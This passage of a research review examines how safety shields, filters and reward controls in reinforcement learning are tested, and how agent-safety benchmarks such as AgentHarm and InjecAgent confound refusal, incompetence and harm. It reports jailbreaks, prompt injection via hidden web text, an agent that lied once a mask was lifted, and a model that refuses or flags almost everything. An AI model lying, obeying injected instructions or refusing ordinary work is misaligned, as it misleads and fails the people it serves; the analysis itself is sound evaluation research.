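Here n is the number of actions, and K_T is the total downward push on the action's logit at s\* after T updates. The proof assumes that invalid actions are always worse than the best valid one and that the network represents s\* similarly to the states already visited. In *Craftax*, the probability of "descend" in places where it would work fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed at roughly 50% or higher.

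The 100-action puzzle did not include this effect, so it may understate how much a mask can help a neural network. The effect also makes it harder to choose a control. Banning the same fixed list of actions everywhere could remove as many options as this mask does, but it would not protect "descend" from suppression. The mask does so by blocking "descend" only where it is useless.

The mask mostly helped agents learn faster. After a billion frames, the agent with the best-performing network scored 45.6 with the mask, and the same kind of agent trained without one scored 43.9.

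Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the masked agent's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the correct mask. This would be a far more complete collapse than in μRTS, but the test may not have simply removed the mask. The results are listed under "predicted" masks, which come from an added part of the network that learns to recognise valid actions, and this agent had no such part. If the test used predictions from an untrained version of that part, it replaced the correct mask with an arbitrary one and may have blocked actions the agent needed.

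When the researchers did train the network to recognise valid actions, the agent scored 43.2 with its own predictions as the mask. It had learned the rule well enough to supply the mask, but the program still had to enforce it. Likewise, an agent that can predict which actions people consider harmful doesn't necessarily avoid them.

### How a shield works

A shield also blocks actions, but it has to work out which ones are dangerous. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two designs. A pre-shield acts as a mask by giving the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, much like Dalal and colleagues' safety layer.

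Both designs need a model of the environment. For each action, the program calculates the risk, the probability of later breaking the safety rule even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterward. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action's risk exceeds it, a pre-shield permits the least risky one.

### A two-by-two test in Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested shields in a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield calculates the risk of a collision up to 15 steps ahead and blocks any corridor where the risk is above 1%, unless every corridor is that risky.

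The main experiment used an agent that earned 10 points for each apple and 100 for a win, and lost 50 for a tie and 100 for a defeat. The researchers trained one version with the shield and one without it, then had each play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without. The table gives the average reward, with the number of wins in brackets.

| | Run without the shield | Run with the shield |
|---|---|---|
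| Trained without the shield | 78.13 (870) | 95.97 (913) |
| Trained with the shield | 39.06 (698) | 93.26 (906) |

With all four results, the effect of training with the shield can be separated from the effect of having it on during the test:

| Change | Calculation | Reward | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the shield in use, after training without it | 95.97 − 78.13 | +17.84 | +43 |
| Adding the shield in use, after training with it | 93.26 − 39.06 | +54.20 | +208 |
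| Adding the shield in training, for use without it | 39.06 − 78.13 | −39.07 | −172 |
| Adding the shield in training, for use with it | 93.26 − 95.97 | −2.71 | −7 |

The whole gain came from having the shield on during the games. Turning it on for an agent trained without it added 17.84 points, while training with the shield lowered the score by 2.71. A researcher who compared only "no shield" with "shield throughout" would find a gain of 15.13 points (93.26 − 78.13) and might credit it to the agent's training.

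The two effects also interact. The shield's benefit was 36.36 points larger for the agent that had trained with it than for the one that had not (54.20 − 17.84). This difference measures how much more the shield-trained agent relied on its shield.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why all four results matter. A simpler agent won 96 of 100 games after training with the shield and 54 after training without it. The shield was used during this test, but the paper doesn't make clear whether both agents had it. If both did, training with the shield greatly improved the agent's play. If only the shield-trained agent did, the 42 extra wins could have come from having the shield during the test.

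### Skill at the game and safety

Reward and wins depend on both task skill and safety, because a crash usually loses the game. With the shield on, the agents never lost through a collision, so those results mainly reflect how well they collected apples and outplayed the other snake. The two agents did about equally well in these games, and a gap of 7 wins in 1,000 games could easily be due to chance.

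The shield-trained agent had therefore learned the task but had not learned to avoid crashes by itself. This is probably the main reason it won 208 fewer games without the shield. Könighofer and colleagues also tested the agents without a shield every 10,000 training steps and counted collisions. The agents trained without a shield had fewer collisions than those trained with one.

They explain that an agent learns to avoid crashes by crashing and losing points. The shield prevents this experience, so a dangerous corridor can look as good to the agent as a safe one. The shield may also have encouraged risky play. The shield-trained agents concentrated on winning by cutting off the other snake, which requires getting close to it. This tactic carries little risk while the shield prevents collisions, but it is dangerous once the shield is removed.

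The 1,000 games in each cell make the averages fairly precise, but they don't show how much the results would vary across training runs. The pattern also appeared with a more cautious agent that earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, although the difference in safety was smaller.

### Telling the agent what the shield blocked

Könighofer and colleagues tried to correct this with informed shields. An informed shield still blocks dangerous actions, but it also penalizes the agent 100 points for each one it blocks. The agent's Q-values for those actions then fall, even though it never takes them.

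| Training | Reward without the shield | Reward with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Ordinary shield | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, 1% risk threshold | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, 50% risk threshold | 45.05 | 96.89 |

The stricter informed shield recovered 54% of the reward the agent had lost by training with an ordinary shield. The more permissive one recovered only 15%, probably because it blocked fewer actions and so gave the agent fewer warnings.

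Even with the stricter version, the agent performed much worse than one that had trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalty explains the gap. The penalty for a crash follows the move that caused it, while the informed shield's penalty follows an earlier move that might lead to a crash several steps later, so the agent may find it harder to work out what the danger is.

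An informed shield changes the agent's Q-values, so some of its effect can remain after the shield is removed. In Jiminy Cricket, the reward penalty also changes the Q-values, but the moral ban does not.

### When performance survived removal

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) reported a more hopeful result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Agents that trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes kept their lead in reward over unshielded agents after the shield was removed. The experiments used six grid-based tasks in which rewards are rare and the agent can't observe everything it needs to know, such as crossing a maze of hidden traps or reaching a door while evading a faster robot.

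In these tasks, the hard part is finding the goal. An unshielded agent moving at random in the trap maze crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one survived to reach the exit after about 47. In another task, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, where the patrolling robots couldn't catch it. Waiting there lost it about 100 points per episode, while the best policy earned 991. Once a shielded agent has found the route to the goal, it can keep following that route without the shield. In *Snake*, by contrast, apples provide frequent rewards, and the agent learned to play well without a shield.

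The shield did not always improve performance. In a rover task, it made the agent turn back to refuel before the fuel ran low. When episodes were very short, an unshielded agent could score higher by risking an empty tank. Similarly, an agent in the 100-action puzzle does better without the ban if the solution is on the banned list.

Carr and colleagues also report safety violations, averaged over the six tasks. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

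| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| For 1,000 episodes, then switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| For 1,000 episodes, then gradually phased out | 27 | 5 |

The paper's abstract says that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". This is nearly true when the shield is removed gradually, but not when it is switched off suddenly. If all 1,867 violations came in the 4,000 episodes after the sudden switch-off, the agent broke the safety rule in 47% of those episodes, compared with 63% for the agent that never had a shield. It kept its advantage in reward but was only somewhat safer.

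These agents also kept learning after the shield was removed, so the experiment does not show how a finished policy behaves without its shield. The sudden and gradual versions trained in the same way for the first 1,000 episodes, so the large difference in their violations must come mainly from what happened afterwards. Carr and colleagues propose that a gradual phase-out teaches the agent not to rely on the shield, because the agent sometimes experiences the consequences of an unsafe action while the shield still blocks most such actions. A test that froze the policy at episode 1,000 would show how much safety the agent had learned from the shielded episodes alone.

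### Removing a constraint where harm pays

In *Snake* and most of the grid tasks, the reward function penalises unsafe behaviour. An agent without a shield can therefore learn to be safe from experience, and an agent trained with a shield should become safer if it keeps training after the shield is removed.

In text games, where some harmful commands earn points, further training could have the opposite effect. As in the 100-action puzzle, an agent trained under a moral ban might behave well just after the ban is removed, then start choosing harmful commands once it discovers that they earn points. Researchers should therefore test the frozen policy first, then separately report what happens when training resumes. The result for the frozen policy still doesn't show whether the agent would give up a reward it knows about.

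*Strategy Masking* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It studies lying in a competitive game, using agents whose estimates of an action's value include a separate dimension for lying. Researchers can change the weight of that dimension after training. An agent trained with lying masked lied up to 70% of the time once they set the weight to 1.

The agent also won less often as the weight rose, so it was not lying simply to win. Unmasking gave it an incentive to lie for its own sake, so the experiment tests whether the agent resists that incentive more than it tests the effect of removing the mask alone. Training with the mask had evidently not made the agent averse enough to lying to resist.

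### The shield researchers' answer: leave it on

Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent needs its shield after training as well as during it. This applies even to agents trained without a shield. The best unshielded *Snake* agent gained 43 wins when the researchers added one. Pranger and Könighofer also found that an unshielded agent crossing slippery ground beside lava reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

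Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, take the same view in their work on drones. Their safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. They acknowledge that an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, but they don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on. To reduce the dependence, they subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

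Adjusted reward = reward − α × (proposed command − corrected command)²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is small when the agent's command was nearly safe, unlike the flat penalty of an informed shield.

Their experiments also show that adding a constraint after training can hurt performance. A drone controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, because the filter kept stopping it from crossing the limits. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate. In *Snake*, the agent trained without the shield had no such difficulty. A mismatch between training and use can therefore lower an agent's score, so a low score after a constraint is removed does not by itself show that the agent lacks restraint.

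*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says that using the same filter in training and in use is critical to its method, because the robot's policy learns to avoid triggering the filter unnecessarily. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for leaving the filter on. It shows, much as Cai and colleagues' proof does for their guard, that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, even if the learner has no information about the filter, so the policy doesn't need to learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

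## Controls that removed the supposed cause of a gain

A removal test shows what an agent has kept from its training, but not whether the content of the constraint caused the gain. Drug trials face a similar problem because patients often improve for reasons unrelated to the drug, such as natural recovery. Researchers therefore give some patients a placebo, a pill without the active ingredient, and credit the drug only with improvement beyond the placebo group's.

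Machine-learning researchers can run a similar test by keeping a training procedure but removing the ingredient that supposedly made it work. They have removed the meaning of the text from text games, rewards for exploring from training on Atari games, and correct feedback from the training of language models. None of these experiments involved a safety constraint, but they show how much of a gain can remain without its supposed cause and how easily such a control can mislead.

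### Text games without readable text

*Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) made the text of text games unreadable to test whether an agent needs some understanding of language to play them well. The agent, DRRN, turns the current description and each available command into vectors (lists of numbers), which it uses to estimate the command's Q-value. Normally a small neural network learns to produce these vectors, and it tends to give similar sentences similar vectors.

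In the altered version, a hash function converts each text into an integer, and a random-number generator turns that integer into a vector. The same text always produces the same vector, but changing a single word produces an unrelated vector. The agent can still recognise a description it has seen before, but it can't tell what the description means.

Yao and colleagues trained both versions on 12 games for 100,000 steps, with three runs per game. At each step, the game software listed the commands that would have an effect, so the agents only had to choose one. A third version received the name of its location instead of the full description, but still received the commands as readable text.

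| Game | Points available | Normal text | Hashed text | Location name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pentari* | 70 | 26.5 | 51.9 | 21.7 |
| *Library* | 30 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| *Ludicorp* | 150 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| *Detective* | 360 | 290 | 290 | 86.3 |
| *Zork I* | 350 | 39.4 | 35.5 | 29.0 |
| Average share of points, all 12 games | | 21% | 25% | 12% |

The hashed agent scored higher than the normal one in five games, the same in six and lower only in *Zork I*. But *Pentari* accounts for 86% of its average lead. Without that game, the hashed agent averages 20.1% and the normal one 19.6%, so hashing the text made little difference.

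The agent that saw only location names did much worse, which suggests that an agent needs to tell situations apart. A meaningless code is enough to distinguish them. The agent trains and is scored on the same game and picks commands from a short list, so it can memorise which ones earned points in which situations. Memorising worked even when the researchers varied the games' random events between episodes, and both versions averaged about 17%.

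Memorised codes do not help an agent in a new game. Yao and colleagues took agents trained on *Zork I*, froze the part that produces the vectors and retrained the rest on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. The hashed agent scored about 0.3 out of 7, and the normal agent scored lower. A fourth version, which had also learned to identify the command that led from one description to the next, scored about 1. Agents trained on *Zork III* from scratch for ten times as long scored 0.4. Language can evidently help an agent in a new game, but ordinary training on a single game may not teach the agent to use it.

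The moral agents in Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI also played the same games they had trained on, so they could have relied on memorised situations.

### What the hash codes left in place

A year later, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, reached a different conclusion about the value of language. They gave the normal DRRN agent extra hashed information about the rooms around it and the latest description of every place it had visited. Its average score on six games rose from 28% to 36%. When they removed the parts that read text and left only the hashes, the average fell to 21%. In *Zork I*, the score dropped from 51.2 to 4.1.

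A lack of information did not cause the codes to fail. Gu and colleagues also tried a code, taken from the game software, that identified the exact state of the game. With this code, the agent averaged 37% when it kept its text encoders and 22% when they were removed.

Yet the hashed agent from 2021 had averaged 34% on the same six games. Gu and colleagues explain that it had separate codes for the latest message, the player's inventory and the location. Two situations with the same inventory therefore shared part of their representation, and the agent could apply what it had learned in one to the other. A single code for the whole state has no such overlap, so a familiar room looks completely new to the agent after a window is opened.

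The 2021 control removed the words' meaning but kept some of the structure of each situation. It showed that an agent could do without word meanings when it had that structure and a list of valid commands. This finding is narrower than the claim that language doesn't matter.

A control for a moral filter could have a similar flaw if it shuffled the filter's harm labels only among commands that begin with the same verb. The shuffled filter would still block "attack" commands more often than "open" commands, so it would keep part of the moral judgement that the control was meant to remove.

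### Exploration bonuses on Atari

In some Atari games an agent has to do a lot correctly before it earns any points. Researchers have tried to help by paying the agent an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

Training reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The constant β scales the bonus. A pseudo-count bonus estimates the number of times, N, that the agent has seen similar screens and gives a bonus of 1/√N, so a screen with a count of four gets half the bonus of a screen with a count of one. Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network and uses the prediction error as the bonus, which is larger on unfamiliar screens.

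The standard test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must get through a series of rooms full of traps. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reported rapid progress on it and called this progress "a strong indicator of the usefulness of pseudo-counts for exploration". Later methods scored higher, but often with a different learning algorithm or length of training as well. The best-known result for random network distillation (RND) used 1.97 billion frames of play, compared with 100 million for pseudo-counts.

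To separate these causes, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues combined each of four bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained every agent for 200 million frames (*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2021). The baseline used ε-greedy exploration, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. The value of ε fell from 100% to 1% over the first million frames.

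The bonuses clearly helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where three of the four averaged close to 5,000 points and the ε-greedy agent did poorly. But with the same learner, RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts, so the apparent progress from one bonus to the next disappeared. The methods also scored higher than in their original papers. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes this mostly to the stronger learning algorithm.

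The advantage over ε-greedy did not carry over to the six other games that researchers classed as hard to explore with rare rewards. Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between the methods there, except that ε-greedy did significantly better in *Gravitar*. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. The scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training, show how uneven the effects were:

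| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 |
| *Solaris* | 2,273 | 1,921 | 2,347 |
| *Freeway* | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 |
| *Robotank* | 62.2 | 4.6 | 62.0 |

(The pseudo-counts here use a model called CTS to judge which screens are similar.)

The researchers had set the size of each bonus using *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might have made the agents explore too much in other games, so they retuned two of the bonuses on five other games. Scores improved on those five, but the overall conclusion held. Training for a billion frames didn't change it either. On the hard games, the extra training helped only RND, and only in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

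Rainbow replays rare but informative experiences more often, so it can learn from an unusual event without a bonus for repeating it. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that this is why bonuses that helped weaker learners added little here. A moral filter could likewise speed up a weak agent that tries many useless commands but do nothing for a language model that rarely tries them.

The ε-greedy agents in this re-test received no bonus. A stricter control would give agents bonuses of the same size at random moments. Without that control, even the success in *Montezuma's Revenge* doesn't prove that rewarding novelty in particular helped.

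### Random rewards in language-model training

Random rewards are much closer to a true placebo. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common training method, GRPO, compares each reward r_i with the others for the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

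Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept this procedure but replaced the correctness check with less informative rewards, including one that amounted to a coin flip. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Before the training, the model had solved 49.4% of these problems.

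| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced 74% of the gain from true rewards. Other reward probabilities, even 0.1%, also worked, although learning speed varied. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, as expected, because every answer received the same reward.

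Unlike Qwen, Llama and OLMo2 models nearly always failed to benefit from random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. Qwen also benefited less on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended. True rewards did clearly better there than the other rewards, whose effects ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

### A habit that training brought out

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python code, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

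If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. The estimate is rough because the model may choose code for easier problems. But Shao and colleagues also raised the untrained model's score by 15 points by making it start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

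The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt unrelated to mathematics that raised Qwen's score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that this work and several other papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations had found. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from learning the test's answer format, and better prompts or settings could have produced those gains without training.

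Subtracting the placebo gain from the full gain leaves 7.7 points, but this may understate what correct feedback taught the model. The subtraction assumes that the model trained with true rewards made all the same improvements as the one trained with random rewards, plus some more. The use of code suggests otherwise. With true rewards, the model used more code at first, then less as it became better at solving problems in ordinary language. Correct feedback seems to have taught it something that random rewards did not.

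### Rival explanations

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so researchers disagree about why they helped.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise by up to 16 percentage points, but one with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes writing code. Without clipping, random rewards would on average push the model in no particular direction. When they turned clipping off, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably, although some runs still improved by chance. They presented the clipping account as a hypothesis in their 2025 version, but in the 2026 revision they give it as the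 explanation and say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in its original training data (contamination). According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the trained model. Training with wrong-answer rewards made Qwen, but not Llama or OLMo, more confident in the correct answers to MATH-500 and worse at predicting the text as a whole. They traced the recall to particular layers of Qwen's network and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting neurons there. Accuracy rose only slightly on LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated control.

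Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that clipping has too small an effect to provide a useful learning signal, and they also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They instead emphasise the model's strength. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, so a coin flip rewards fewer of them. But Shao and colleagues had pointed out that if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. A model's strength may therefore be a better explanation of why random rewards do little damage than of why they improve the model.

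Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since these studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible. A model could have memorised some answers and also have a useful habit of writing code, and random rewards could bring out both.

### Identical answers and rewards, different models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested how much the effect of training on random rewards depends on the model itself. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and a later one that had also trained on 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Each version wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both versions on both sets, so that each learned from the same answers and rewards.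 They repeated this 16 times.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

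The later version gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. It still mattered, because switching to the later version's answers added 2.3 points to the earlier version's gain and 9.2 points to the later version's. As with the shield in *Snake*, each factor's effect depended on the other.

The gains varied widely between runs. When the later version learned from the earlier one's answers, it ended at 18% on average but reached 80% in its best run. A researcher who ran this control only once could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

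In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens, so there was nothing to solve and no familiar question to recall. Random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run exceeded 23% without it. The instruction was apparently enough to prompt some useful behaviour, which random rewards could then strengthen. Memorised test answers can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because the problems in these tests were new, but they may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

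Random rewards helped only some versions of the model. Near the end of general training, true rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Across 12 versions from the next stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model can already almost do. They see this as a way around an old problem with probes, small programs that researchers train to detect what a model knows from its internal activity. A probe learns from correct labels, so its success may show only that the probe itself has learned the task, whereas random rewards can't reveal the answers.

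### A meaningless safety constraint

For a safety constraint, the equivalent of a random reward is a filter or penalty with shuffled harm labels, which is a kind of size-matched control. Any gain in progress or fall in harm that remains with shuffled labels must come from the learner and the procedure.

A reversed signal, such as the constraint in the version of GALAD that favoured bad behaviour, can contain useful information or do damage of its own, so it is a poor guide to what a neutral one would do. In the experiments on Qwen, rewarding wrong answers raised accuracy by more than rewarding answers by coin flip did. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that the model still had to produce a clear answer to earn the reward.

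Less harm under a meaningless constraint could also reflect a real change in the agent. A language model may already tend to avoid violence, and almost any further training might strengthen that tendency, just as random rewards made Qwen write code more often. The agent might then behave better even after the constraint is removed, and so pass a removal test, although the constraint's moral content did not cause the improvement.

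How much of a gain comes from the content can also depend on the agent tested. Correct feedback seems to raise Qwen's score on MATH-500 only a little more than random rewards do, whereas with Llama or OLMo2 it seems to account for nearly the whole gain. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend comparing any new reward with random and format-only rewards, on more than one family of models and on tests written after the models' training data ended. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Research on moral agents in text games is similarly narrow, since most of the Jiminy Cricket agents build on CALM. A shuffled filter that did not help CALM could still help another agent.

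## Safety benchmarks for language-model agents: inability, refusal and fewer tools

The controls described so far compare versions of the same agent, but published safety scores for language-model agents usually compare different models, which differ in ability as well as in willingness to do harm. An agent may have a low harm score because it declined to do harm, tried and failed, refused nearly every request, or lacked the tool it needed.

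*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do if it tries) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Value learning changes propensities, but many safety scores depend on both.

### A constant answer that outscores five models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, shows a model records of what other agents did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

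F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals π, the share of all records that are unsafe. The formula then becomes

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If 90% of the records were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.947.

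The table adds specificity (the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless) and balanced accuracy (the average of specificity and recall). The models' recall, and the F1 scores of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano, are calculated from the other published figures.

| | Specificity | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
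| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Llama-3.1-8B calls almost everything unsafe, yet its F1 score ties with o3-mini's and is well above GPT-4.1-nano's. Specificity alone would be no better, because a model that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy gives a score of 0.5 to a model that always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe". Judging a harm filter only by the harm it catches has the same problem as judging these models by F1 or specificity alone, because a filter that blocks everything catches all the harm.

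### When failure counts as safety

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gives agents openly malicious requests, such as finding a host for a website that sells illegal drugs and writing its code. Each task requires several tools. The harm score is the share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets, averaged across tasks. A language model separately judges whether the agent refused.

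Wang and colleagues define a model's AgentHarm safety as one minus its harm score, which leaves the refusal judgement out. An agent that agrees to commit fraud and then bungles it therefore gets credit for safety. The harm score is roughly the product of willingness and skill:

harm score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × average score on the tasks the agent accepts

AgentHarm also includes a harmless version of each task, such as building a website that sells handmade crafts. These results from the 2024 study show how much skill matters. The last row uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop the model from refusing.

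| Model | Harm score | Refused | Harm score on accepted tasks | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 22.0% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.7% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.4% | 75.5% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 93.9% | 40.6% | 42.7% |
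| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbroken | 27.5% | 33.3% | 39.1% | 42.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini had almost the same harm score, but GPT-4o mini refused far more often and was better at the tasks it accepted. Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused about equally often, yet Claude's harm score was nearly three times as high. Claude was much better at the harmless tasks too, so skill probably explains most of the difference.

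Even the jailbroken Llama-3.1-8B looks safer than GPT-4o did without a jailbreak (0.73 against 0.52), although GPT-4o refused more requests.

The problem also arises when an attacker, not the user, wants the harm. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text the agent will read. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes WASP, a benchmark in which such attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. Agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which WASP's developers called "security by incompetence". This protection should weaken as agents become more capable.

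### Llama-3.1-8B's top score

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks in the 2026 audit. It was also one of the weakest models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so inability is an obvious possible explanation for its high safety score.

The 2024 data suggest that refusal mattered more. If Llama-3.1-8B had accepted every harmful task and performed as it did on the harmless ones, its safety score would have been about 0.57. Its actual score was 0.97 because it refused 94% of the harmful tasks.

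The audit's 0.89 is harder to break down because Wang and colleagues don't give refusal rates for individual models. They used 44 tasks, while the 2024 public test set had 264, including variants with hints or fewer details. If Llama-3.1-8B was as skilled in the audit as on the harmful tasks it accepted in 2024, a safety score of 0.89 implies that it refused roughly 73% of requests. A model with the same refusal rate and GPT-4o's skill would score about 0.76 and rank around fifth instead of first. But Llama-3.1-8B may have been less skilled in the audit. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 models often struggled to write tool calls in the required format, and they added a special prompt to help.

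Format errors clearly affected the model on InjecAgent, the audit's main test of prompt injection. It gave valid outputs for only 116 of 300 items, and its score depends on what researchers do with the rest:

| Treatment of invalid outputs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 31.9% | 71.0% |
| Count them as successful attacks | 12.3% | 70.3% |
| Count them as safe | 73.7% | 71.3% |

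If invalid outputs count as safe, Llama-3.1-8B scores as safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash because it failed to produce a usable answer most of the time. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from their main score and reported as bounds the scores that count them as safe and as unsafe. More capable models tended to produce more valid outputs, so excluding the invalid ones doesn't make the comparison neutral either.

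There is some evidence that AgentHarm safety reflects more than poor tool use. Across 19 models, it correlated at 0.69 with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model. After adjusting for general knowledge, it also correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test that required no tools. Replacing AgentHarm safety with the refusal rate barely changed the second correlation (0.67). The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) and leaves out two models that had no valid AgentHarm result.

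### Different rankings and a trade-off that disappeared

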